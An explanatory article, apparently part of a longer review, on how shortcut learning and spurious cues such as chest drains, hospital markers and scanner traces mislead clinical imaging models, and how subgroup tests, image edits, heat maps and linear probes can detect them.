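# Mechanistic interpretability for detecting spurious correlations in clinical machine-learning models

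## What is a spurious correlation in a clinical model?

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often confirm it with a chest X-ray and commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube between the ribs that lets the air out. The tube shows up clearly on X-rays taken while it is in place, so hospital archives hold many images that show both a collapsed lung and a drain. Clinical machine-learning models train on these archives, learning from labelled past cases to estimate whether a new patient has a disease. A model trained to recognise pneumothorax can score well on such images by detecting the tube and ignoring the lung. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal computations that turn a trained network's input into its output, is one way to check whether a model does this.

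Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, had a radiologist review the errors of a pneumothorax model on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. In the test images, 80% of the pneumothorax cases had a chest drain, but cases without one were common among those the model missed. They call the drain a "non-causal" image feature because doctors insert it only after making the diagnosis. They also note that an untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. A model that relies on drains is therefore more likely to miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

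### Spurious correlation, shortcut, confounder

A spurious correlation is a link between an input cue and the label that holds in the available data but is not evidence of the disease and may fail elsewhere. (The label is the answer attached to each training example, here "pneumothorax" or "no pneumothorax".) *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey that tries to unify the field's vocabulary, formally defines a spurious correlation as one between the label and any input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Even a perfect correlation can be spurious under this definition.

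A statistic alone therefore cannot show whether a correlation is spurious, because someone must first define the task. A chest drain is good evidence if a hospital wants to count last year's treated pneumothoraces, but it is useless for diagnosing a patient who has just come in.

A spurious correlation is a property of the data, and a model trained on that data has a shortcut if it uses the spurious cue for its predictions. Two models trained on the same X-rays could differ in whether they use the drain as a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave an influential definition of shortcuts by behaviour, as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. The term is used loosely, and *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) applies it to the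 correlation itself.

A confounder is a factor, such as a hospital, scanner or treatment, that is linked to both the input and the label and so can create a spurious correlation. In causal inference, the term has a stricter meaning, a common cause of two things. A hospital with its own scanner and its own mix of patients would meet this definition, but a treatment would not, because it follows from the disease. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, describe the standard case, in which a confounder links a second attribute to the diagnosis. The attribute and the diagnosis both leave traces in the image, and the correlation between them can weaken or even reverse when the model is used on new patients.

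The remedy for a spurious correlation depends on its origin. *Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Drains appear alongside collapsed lungs wherever doctors treat collapsed lungs, so a larger dataset will not remove the correlation. If a text stamp happens to appear only on one ward's X-rays, that correlation is an accident of sampling, and better sampling could weaken it.

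### A drain detector and 1,000 patients

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, 100 show a pneumothorax, and 80 of those also show a drain. Of the other 900, 18 show a drain, for example because the lung has already re-expanded or because the drain is there to remove fluid. One model uses only the drain, predicting pneumothorax if and only if a drain is present. Another model uses only the appearance of the lung and makes the same number of errors.

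| Group | X-rays | Drain-reading model: correct | Lung-reading model: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, drain | 80 | 80 | 64 |
| Pneumothorax, no drain | 20 | 0 | 16 |
| No pneumothorax, drain | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| No pneumothorax, no drain | 882 | 882 | 864 |
| All | 1,000 | 962 | 962 |

Both models have an accuracy of 96.2%, a sensitivity (the share of sick patients that the model flags) of 80%, and a specificity (the share of healthy patients that it clears) of 98%. But the drain-reading model flags none of the 20 untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis, while the lung-reading model flags 16 of them.

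AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual headline metric in this literature, does not distinguish the two models either. It is the probability that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. In 0.80 × 0.98 = 78.4% of such pairs, the sick patient has a drain and the healthy one does not, so the drain-reading model ranks them correctly. In another 21.2%, both patients have a drain or neither does, and the resulting tie counts half. The model's AUROC is therefore 0.784 + 0.106 = 0.89, and the lung-reading model has the same AUROC if it also gives only yes-or-no answers. Among patients without drains, the drain-reading model's AUROC drops to 0.5 because it gives them all the same score.

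Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the subgroup where a model does worst, does separate the two models. In the table, it is 0% for the drain-reading model and 80% for the lung-reading one. Calculating it requires a record of which patients had a drain. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the subgroups in which medical models fail do not always match the metadata available to developers. That metadata usually includes age and sex but often omits tubes such as drains.

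Suppose the hospital installs the drain-detecting model in its emergency department, where one patient in ten still has a pneumothorax but nobody has a drain yet. Sensitivity falls from 80% to zero. Accuracy falls only to 90%, because the model predicts no pneumothorax for every patient, which is correct for nine in ten.

Standard training adjusts a network until its outputs agree with the labels on past cases. *Navigating Shortcuts* explains that images and labels don't specify how the task should be solved, and that networks tend to rely on whichever predictive cue is easier to learn or less noisy. For example, a bright, sharp-edged drain tube may be easier to learn than the rim of a collapsed lung, which can be a faint line. The usual test of a trained model is unlikely to reveal reliance on such a cue, because the test images normally come from the same archive as the training images.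 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy stays high.

### Four kinds of clinical shortcut

The drain is an example of a treatment trace, a mark that care leaves on the record after someone has recognised the disease. Treatment traces are awkward because they are medically meaningful, and a radiologist would also mention the drain in the report.

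Acquisition shortcuts come from how the image was made: the scanner, the projection (the direction in which the beam crosses the body), the patient's position, or a text stamp in the corner. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% carried a pneumonia label, with X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The team also trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the images from each of these two sites. The hospital is the confounder, and its traces in the image are the cues. Geirhos and colleagues mention one such cue, a metal token specific to the hospital. Patient position can work in the same way. *Discovery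 of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a study of COVID-19 models, hypothesizes that sicker patients lie down for the X-ray while others stand, but did not establish this.

Documentation habits can create spurious correlations in clinical text, as scanners can in images. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) examined a classifier that sorts notes from MIMIC-CXR, a public set of chest X-rays and reports, into "finding" and "no finding". Notes on sick patients name the disease, whereas notes on healthy patients often say that the examination showed nothing, so the classifier came to treat the phrase "chest examination" as a sign of health. Adding the phrase to every note raised the share of "no finding" notes that the classifier caught by 2.1% and lowered the share of "finding" notes it caught by 2.2%, although no patient's condition had changed. These shifts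 are small, but the classifier also labeled a sentence that explicitly reported signs of disease as "no finding". Such cues are also unreliable because templated wording changes between sites, between specialties and over time, according to *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026).

A model that uses a demographic shortcut bases its predictions on patient characteristics such as age. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a network to diagnose congestive heart failure on a dataset skewed so that the disease was correlated with age over 63. On test patients for whom that correlation did not hold, the network's AUROC was 0.66. They then took a network whose image-processing layers had been trained on an unskewed pneumonia task, and fitted only its last layer to the skewed data. This network reached 0.84, so the X-rays contained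 better evidence of heart failure than ordinary training had extracted.

*Source Matters* (Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues, 2024) sorts the confounders of medical images differently, into patient-level ones (demographic or anatomical) and environment-level ones (external objects such as devices and tags, or imaging properties such as noise and blur). Under this scheme, a chest drain and a text stamp are both external objects. Separating them helps with diagnosis. The drain is there because of the disease and the stamp because of the hospital, so they will stop being predictive in different places. The scheme has no category for documentation because it covers only images.

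How far a cue spreads across an image also matters when searching for it inside a model. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, distinguish localised cues, such as a drain, from diffuse ones, such as the noise pattern of a particular scanner, which nobody can point to in an image. Some demographic cues are just as hard to point to. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images where human experts could see no sign of it.

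### Inside the network

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and outputs the resulting list. The first layer receives the pixel values of the X-ray, or numbers that represent the words of a note, and the last one produces the score for pneumothorax. Training sets the weights. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it produces for one input.

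An activation with 1,000 entries is a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space that stands for one recognisable property, such as "chest drain". To measure how strongly a feature is present, one multiplies the activation by the direction entry by entry and adds up the products. Networks seldom reserve a single entry for a single property, so features are directions rather than single entries. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Metzger, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes how a concept such as "heart failure" spreads over many entries, each of which also carries parts of other concepts. This overlap, called superposition, lets a network represent more features than its activations have entries. Because of it, finding the directions takes special methods such as sparse autoencoders.

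Many recent models are transformers, which keep a separate activation for every word of a text or every small patch of an image. Attention heads move information between these positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights that add up to one and mixes in information from the other positions in those proportions. For instance, a head could copy information about a tube from a patch at the side of the chest to the position from which the model computes its diagnosis. The convolutional networks in many of the chest X-ray studies above are an older design and have no attention heads.

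A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one computation. In a hypothetical chest-drain circuit, early-layer features detect thin bright lines, a later feature combines parallel lines into a tube, an attention head copies the result to another position, and output weights raise the pneumothorax score. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) mentions real examples from outside medicine, such as curve detectors in image networks and "induction heads" in language models, which continue a repeated sequence by copying what came after its earlier occurrence. The same paper argues that researchers had established that spurious correlations occur in medical models but had not identified the mechanism.

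A mechanistic explanation makes a claim about a model's internal parts that an intervention can test. Other kinds of explanation include a list of influential inputs, a picture with the important region marked, or a language model's written justification of its own answer. The claim that a model diagnoses pneumothorax from the chest drain is about behaviour. A mechanistic version would be that a particular direction in layer 10 carries information about the drain and that the output depends on it. If this is true, removing the direction will lower the pneumothorax score for patients with drains and leave the score for other patients roughly unchanged. If removing it changes nothing, the claim is wrong. Such claims are usually modest in scope. Metzger and colleagues caution that a sparse autoencoder breaks down the activations of one layer and does not reconstruct the model's processing from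 end to end.

### Encoded, used, invalid

A model encodes a property if one can read the property from the model's activations, and it uses the property if changing it inside the model changes the prediction. Much of the difficulty of internal audits is in determining whether a model uses a property it encodes, and a toy calculation shows why.

Suppose two models each have a final activation with only two entries. The first is 1 if the X-ray shows a drain, the second is 1 if the edge of a collapsed lung is visible, and each is 0 otherwise. Both models compute a weighted sum of the entries, subtract 2, and report a pneumothorax if the result is above zero. The drain-reading model has the weights (4, 0) and the lung-reading model has (0, 4). For a patient with a drain whose lung is still visibly collapsed, both models have the activation (1, 1), so inspecting the activations would reveal the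 drain in both. Both also have the same score, 4 − 2 = 2. Setting the drain entry to 0 inside each model lowers the drain-reading model's score to −2, which flips its diagnosis, but leaves the lung-reading model's score at 2.

Let *h* be the final activation, *v* the unit vector that represents the drain, and *w* the output weights. Removing the drain component from *h* changes the score by −(*h*·*v*)(*w*·*v*), where · is the dot product. The first factor, *h*·*v*, measures how strongly the activation expresses the drain, and the second, *w*·*v*, measures how much the output depends on it. A test that only reads the activations gives information about only the first factor. This formula does not hold for earlier layers, because further non-linear steps follow them, so researchers have to alter the activation, run the rest of the network and compare the outputs.

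An internal audit of a clinical model therefore has to establish whether the model encodes the cue, whether its prediction depends on the cue, and whether the cue is medically invalid.

Jabbour and colleagues trained networks to predict a patient's sex from a single chest X-ray with an AUROC of 0.96, and age with an AUROC above 0.90. These results show that the image contains this information, but a network trained to diagnose pneumothorax might discard it rather than encode it. Finding out requires examining that network's own activations.

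Models can depend on a spurious feature to varying degrees. A real pneumothorax model probably responds to both the lung and the chest drain, so a useful test measures how much the prediction changes, and for which patients, when the drain feature changes. *Navigating Shortcuts* describes a similar method called ShorT, which systematically alters how strongly a model encodes a sensitive attribute such as age and measures the effect on performance and fairness. If performance and fairness hardly change, the model may encode the attribute without doing much harm.

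Measuring a model's activations cannot show whether a correlation is clinically valid. Jabbour and colleagues point out that older adults are at greater risk of pneumonia, so a model that uses age to diagnose it may be relying on a link that holds across hospitals, and removing that link could make the diagnosis worse. The chest drain is one of the clearest examples of a spurious cue in medicine, but even there the wording of the question matters. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) had a language model rate internal features of a chest X-ray network, asking in one version whether a feature marks a tube, drain, catheter or line, and in the other whether it marks a cue that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The second question takes medical knowledge as well as the ability to recognise what is in the image, and doctors can disagree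 about what counts as evidence.

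## What do accuracy tests and heat maps miss?

In most checks on a clinical model, the tester changes the hospital, the group of patients or the image and records what happens to the output, without looking inside the model. These checks take fewer resources than internal analysis and don't require access to the model's activations. Testers have also used them to find many of the best-known medical shortcuts, including the chest drain.

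### Testing at another hospital

Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that testing a model on data from its training hospitals can overstate how well it works elsewhere. They trained a network on pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC for pneumonia was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from a third, in Indiana.

The network did about as well in Indiana as at its two home hospitals when the team scored those separately; it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The pooled figure was higher because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, so the network could rank many pairs of patients correctly just by recognising the hospital.

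To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the team assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had 5% pneumonia overall, and only the split between the hospitals varied. With equal rates, the AUROC was 0.739 on the pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia. Still, the gap between the pooled and Indiana results widened when the hospital became a useful cue, which is strong evidence that the networks used it.

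A drop in performance at a new hospital is hard to interpret without such an experiment. The new patients may have milder disease, or the new hospital may label its images differently. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, tried to rule out such explanations. They trained networks on a dataset whose COVID-19 cases all came from journal figures and websites, while the other X-rays all came from the NIH. On X-rays from Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. The loss persisted when the team counted as positive only Spanish X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and simpler models did no better. The team concluded that spurious correlations were the best remaining explanation, but the test could not identify which cues the networks used.

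A model can also pass an external test while relying on a shortcut. Zech and colleagues warn that a model exploiting common medical practice, such as the use of chest drains, may generalise well but have little clinical use. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the projection of the X-ray at new hospitals too. If either is linked to the disease at both the original and new hospitals, a shortcut based on it will still work.

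External tests can also miss a shortcut when the new images lack the cue. In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) stamped symbols onto training X-rays so that each symbol usually agreed with one of five findings, such as an enlarged heart. They then tested the network on 234 X-rays from a different collection. Without symbols, its average AUROC was 0.872, slightly above the 0.866 of a network trained on clean images. The AUROC rose to 1.000 when they stamped the symbol only on patients who had the finding, and fell to 0.001 when they stamped it only on patients who did not. Testing only on unmarked X-rays would not have revealed this dependence on the symbols. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that the planted link was stronger than most real ones, but a hospital's own text stamp would also be absent from X-rays taken elsewhere.

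Building a model for a single hospital doesn't remove the problem either. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department, and it made no mistakes on 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with inverted colours. The team noticed this only by looking through the images by hand.

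### Testing by subgroup

A subgroup test splits patients by a suspected cue and scores the model on each group separately. After a radiologist noticed that a model missed cases without drains, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues labelled the drains in the test images and compared the model's performance with and without them. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues later repeated the comparison with models trained on up to 24,000 X-rays from CheXpert, another public collection. The table gives AUROCs for pneumothorax, using the largest training set from the later study.

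| Study and test images | Mixed cases | Cases with drains | Cases without drains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, CXR14 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, CXR14 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The gap appears in both collections, even though two data science students without medical training labelled the drains in CheXpert and a radiologist labelled those in the other collection. The right-hand column matters most for a hospital.

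The gap does not prove that the models use the drain. Doctors may be more likely to drain large collapses, which are easier to see, and a model that used only the lung would then also do better on the drained patients. Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax would help to separate the two explanations, because a model that relied on the drain would wrongly flag them, but Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues included no such patients in their tests. Whether or not they use the drain, the models must use something else, perhaps the lung, because on cases without drains they scored above the 0.5 expected of a pure drain detector.

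Subgroup testing also requires someone to think of the subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a list of subgroups drawn up in advance is limited by its author's understanding, and that new treatments can make it obsolete. Reviewing errors by eye, as their radiologist did, depends on the reviewer recognising a pattern, and rare but dangerous groups are easy to miss. *Beyond Metadata* reports a similar weakness in training methods that protect the worst-performing group, because they need to know the groups or have enough information to approximate them.

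Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to automate the search by clustering the pneumothorax cases according to the network's activations just before the output. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of patients had a drain, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. An auditor comparing the clusters could well have spotted the drains. But the same procedure failed on bone X-rays, where 29% of the images in one cluster and 26% in the other showed metal implants.

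### Editing the image

Editing the image gives more direct evidence because it changes the cue but not the patient. DeGrave and colleagues suspected that their COVID-19 networks relied on laterality markers, the letters that label the left or right side of the body, because the positive and negative images came from sources with different marker styles. They swapped the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray.

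They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of COVID-19. For the positive image, the log odds fell by 5.63, which means the predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280. For the negative image, the log odds rose by 13.85, which means the predicted odds rose by a factor of about a million.

Pasting anything into an X-ray might change a network's output, so the team also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Their p-values imply that none of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as the marker did, and that only four raised the negative image's score by more. To test the effect of patient position, they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images. The log odds rose by 6.57, and only four of 1,000 random patches raised them by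 more. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the network can depend heavily on such cues but not how often it does.

Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, measured the effect over a whole test set. In their collection of skin photographs, 46% of the benign lesions appeared next to a coloured calibration patch and none of the malignant ones did. When they pasted patches into 361 photographs of malignant lesions, the classifier's sensitivity fell from 0.886 to 0.191. They also erased the patches from benign photographs, using an inpainting network to fill the gaps with plausible skin. Specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788, so the classifier still recognised most benign lesions without the patch.

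Their controls show that an edit can change predictions for reasons other than the shortcut. A pasted patch might hide something important, so they also filled the same areas with artificial skin, and the predictions changed far less. They then retrained the classifier on photographs from which they had erased every patch, so it could not have learned the shortcut. Pasting in patches still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. They suggest this happened because the patches were unlike anything in its training data. If so, some of the original classifier's larger drop may have had the same cause.

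Deleting a cue can go wrong in the same way, because covering a drain with a black or grey rectangle also makes an X-ray look unnatural. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, avoid this problem by leaving patches out, since transformers can process an incomplete image. They divide the image into 196 patches, leave out one at a time and record how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. Then they divide the average fall for patches outside a box drawn around the object by the average fall for patches inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the surroundings matter more than the object. For a chest X-ray, the ratio depends heavily on where the box is drawn, since a drain that runs across the collapsed lung would count as part of the object. Leaving out one patch at a time may also understate the role of a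 long tube, because most of the tube stays visible.

These edits all start from a cue or region that someone has chosen, but a generative model can propose the edit instead. It can produce a counterfactual image, which is a version of a patient's X-ray, changed as little as possible, that receives a different diagnosis. *Training calibration-based counterfactual explainers for deep learning models in medical image analysis* (Thiagarajan, Thopalli and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an optimisation problem. Given an image *x*, a classifier *F* and a chosen diagnosis *y*, the goal is to find the image *x̄* that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *x̄*), while *F*(*x̄*) = *y* and *x̄* still resembles a real X-ray. If the nearest "pneumonia" version of a healthy patient's X-ray has a new marker in the corner, the classifier may be relying on that marker.

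DeGrave and colleagues used a related method, training one network to make negative X-rays look positive and another to do the reverse. The altered images had denser or clearer lungs, which makes medical sense, but they often had different markers and borders too. The networks learned how the two sets of images differ, whether or not the classifiers used those differences. The classifiers reliably changed their diagnosis for the altered images, but the edits changed several features at once, so this result alone doesn't show that the markers caused the change in diagnosis.

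Thiagarajan and colleagues warn that the search can introduce irrelevant changes, especially when a classifier's confidence scores poorly reflect its accuracy. For their own pneumonia classifier, the changes were concentrated in the chest, which they took as evidence that it had not learned shortcuts such as scanner traces. That reasoning works for cues in the background but not for cues within the chest, such as a chest drain.

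### What a heat map shows

A heat map can be made without editing any images. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how quickly the diagnostic score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. A single backward pass through the network, like those used in training, computes this rate for every pixel. The map then colours each pixel by the size of its rate. Although the calculation uses the network's internals, the map shows only how sensitive the score is to each pixel.

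A plain gradient can miss an important cue. If a model is already certain that a drain is present, making the tube slightly brighter may not change the score, so the tube stays dark on the map. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which reduces this problem by comparing the X-ray *x* with reference X-rays *x*′. The importance of pixel *i* is

φᵢ(*x*) = E[(*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ],

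where *f* is the model's score, α is a random number between 0 and 1, and E is the average over many choices of *x*′ and α. In practice, one blends the patient's X-ray with a reference image, computes the gradient for the blend, multiplies it by the difference in brightness between the two originals, and repeats. Some of the blends contain only a faint tube, to which the model may still be sensitive.

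Even a perfectly calculated heat map assigns importance to places in an image, not to properties of what is there. If a drain runs beside the edge of a collapsed lung, the maps for a model that uses the drain and a model that uses the lung edge can highlight the same region. Coarse maps make this worse. The maps that Zech and colleagues drew had only 7 × 7 cells, each covering about 32 × 32 pixels of the image. Heat maps also help less when a cue is spread across the image, because a map that highlights most of the image gives an auditor little idea of what to look for. In the same study, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify an NIH X-ray with at least 95% certainty.

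In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether heat maps reveal a shortcut to someone who does not already suspect it. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They classed a model as spurious if adding the signal to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as normal if every signal switched fewer than 10%. They therefore knew which models used the shortcut, which is rarely known for clinical models.

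They compared maps using a similarity score on which two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For hand X-rays with the tag, the spurious model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag alone, depending on the method. But the maps of the normal model, which did not use the tag, also scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an auditor could easily have raised a false alarm. For the blurred background, none of the heat-map methods worked reliably.

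The team also compared the two models' maps on images without the tag, which represent the situation of an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the paper's rule of thumb, so the maps did differ. But an auditor would normally have no sound model to compare against, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag.

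In a further experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among participants who received no warning about spurious signals, the median rating for a spurious model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with heat maps. With heat maps, the median was also 3 among those who were warned. The only group that rejected the spurious model, with a median of 2, had been warned and used TCAV, a method that tests a model's dependence on a concept the user names in advance. The participants did not judge medical images, and radiologists might notice things on an X-ray that these participants would miss.

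Other researchers disagree about how far to generalise this result. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods when the user does not know the cue, and its subtitle suggests that some of them may be effective. Kang and colleagues are more sceptical, and cite earlier work in which some methods produced plausible maps even for networks with random weights.

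Heat maps have still helped to find real shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues' maps highlighted markers and image edges, and the team then tested the markers by swapping them. Palepu and Beam found that their network's maps clearly highlighted the planted symbols. Adebayo and colleagues themselves conclude that heat maps can confirm that a model relies on a visible cue if the auditor already suspects that cue and looks at images that contain it. Heat maps are therefore a reasonable way to identify possible shortcuts, provided that someone then tests them by editing the images.

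### When to look inside

If a hospital suspects that a model relies on a text stamp, it should erase the stamp from a few hundred X-rays, paste it onto a few hundred others and count the diagnoses that change. With suitable controls, this tests whether the stamp causes the model to change its diagnosis. The test works on a commercial model whose weights are secret, and it takes only one prediction per edited image. Analyzing the model's internals would be slower and would add little for this purpose.

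The case for internal methods is stronger when nobody suspects a particular spurious correlation. The inverted colours at Mount Sinai were discovered by luck, after researchers had already found that a network could tell the departments apart. An auditor who could list the properties a model represents might notice an odd one without having thought of it beforehand, though someone would still have to interpret the list.

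Other cues are easy to identify but hard to remove from an image. Nauta and colleagues say their method requires a cue that can be identified and cut out. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, show that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the scanner and its settings, can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays. Blurring an image can imitate another scanner, but it may also blur the signs of disease. Age is even harder to remove because it affects the bones, heart and lungs together, and an edit that made a patient look younger could remove real evidence of heart failure. One might avoid this problem by changing the model's internal representation of age instead of the image, if the model keeps age separate from disease.

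Editing an image also cannot show where in the network the dependence lies. Two models might respond identically when a drain is removed from the image, even though a single feature carries the information to the output in one model and dozens of features each carry a little in the other. To correct the model without retraining it, a developer could suppress the single feature in the first, but the second would be much harder to correct.

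## Is the confounder encoded inside the model?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations instead of from the image. If a probe can predict from the activations which patients have a chest drain, the model encodes the drain. Probing requires only access to the activations and a set of X-rays labeled for the suspected cue, so it is a natural starting point for an internal audit.

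### Fitting a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a pneumothorax model encodes drains. The auditor freezes the model's weights and runs a few thousand X-rays through it, each labelled "drain" or "no drain". For each X-ray, the auditor saves the activation *h* at one layer. A layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of numbers for each pattern it detects, so the auditor usually averages each grid to get one number per pattern.

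The auditor then fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability *p* of a drain as

*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The list *w* holds one weight for each entry of *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting means choosing *w* and *b* to minimise

−(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*c*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ + (1 − *c*ᵢ) log(1 − *p*ᵢ)] + λ‖*w*‖²,

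where *n* is the number of X-rays and *c*ᵢ is 1 if X-ray *i* shows a drain and 0 otherwise. The sum penalises confident wrong answers. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit accidents of the sample. Finally, the auditor calculates the probe's AUROC on X-rays from new patients. Repeating this at every layer shows where in the network the drain becomes readable.

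The probe is deliberately simple because a large network trained on the activations might learn to detect the drain itself by combining scattered traces of the image. Its success would then reflect that network's abilities more than what the model encodes. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the activations. Its weights *w* also give a candidate direction for the "chest drain" feature, although that direction may include anything that tends to accompany a drain.

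### Controls

If an activation has 1,000 entries and the auditor has fewer than 1,000 X-rays, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random. As one control, the auditor can shuffle the drain labels, refit the probe and test it on new patients. Repeating this many times shows the range of scores that chance alone can produce, which should centre on an AUROC of 0.5. The probe trained on the real labels has to score clearly higher.

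The test set must also exclude every patient in the training set. CXR14 contains more than three X-rays per patient on average, so a random split of the images would put many patients in both sets. A probe could then succeed by recognising a patient whose drain it had already seen. Shuffling the labels image by image would not expose this mistake, because it also removes the tendency of one patient's X-rays to share a label.

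The third control is to balance the data on the diagnosis. In the hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays described earlier, 80 of the 98 patients with drains had a pneumothorax, compared with 20 of the 902 without drains. If a model encoded pneumothorax perfectly and drains not at all, a probe could still appear to detect drains by using the diagnosis. It would be right for 81.6% of the patients with drains and 97.8% of those without. For yes-or-no answers, the AUROC is the average of these two figures, so the probe would score 0.90 for a cue the model does not encode. To prevent this, the auditor can fit and test the probe on patients who all have the same diagnosis, or select patients so that pneumothorax is equally common with and without drains.

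Models can use other factors as proxies for the target in the same way. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. The networks predicted age and sex accurately, including at other institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not generalise well. The experiments suggested that the networks relied on known confounders to predict race.

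### Following the diagnosis through the layers

Probes can also predict the diagnosis itself. An auditor trains one on each layer to recognise pneumothorax and tracks how their confidence changes from the first layer to the last. This requires no labels for the drain, but the resulting curve does not show which cue the model relies on.

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, measured a probe's confidence as |*f*(*x*) − 0.5|, where *f*(*x*) is the probe's probability of disease for image *x*. This ranges from 0 (no confidence) to 0.5 (full confidence). They expected a shortcut to make the probes more confident, and to do so at earlier layers, because a shortcut is usually easier to detect than the disease.

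To test this, they trained convolutional networks on 2,914 X-rays from CheXpert, half with pneumothorax and half with no finding. One network used the original images. For the others, they added a cue that correlated perfectly with the diagnosis: faint random noise over the whole image, a small square in a fixed place, or a small square in a varying place. The noise imitates traces left by a scanner, and the squares imitate tags and devices.

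Noise made the probes far more confident than those of the clean network from the earliest layers, while squares raised confidence mostly in the later layers. Boland and colleagues suggest that a network can pick up the simple, low-level patterns in noise almost immediately but needs several layers to assemble a shape.

The networks relied on the planted cues. The team compared sensitivity between patients whose images followed the planted pattern and patients whose images contradicted it. The difference was 1.00 for the noise and the fixed square and 0.99 for the moving square, so the networks caught almost every sick patient in the first group and almost none in the second. For the clean network, the differences on the same kinds of image were 0.13, 0.02 and 0.02.

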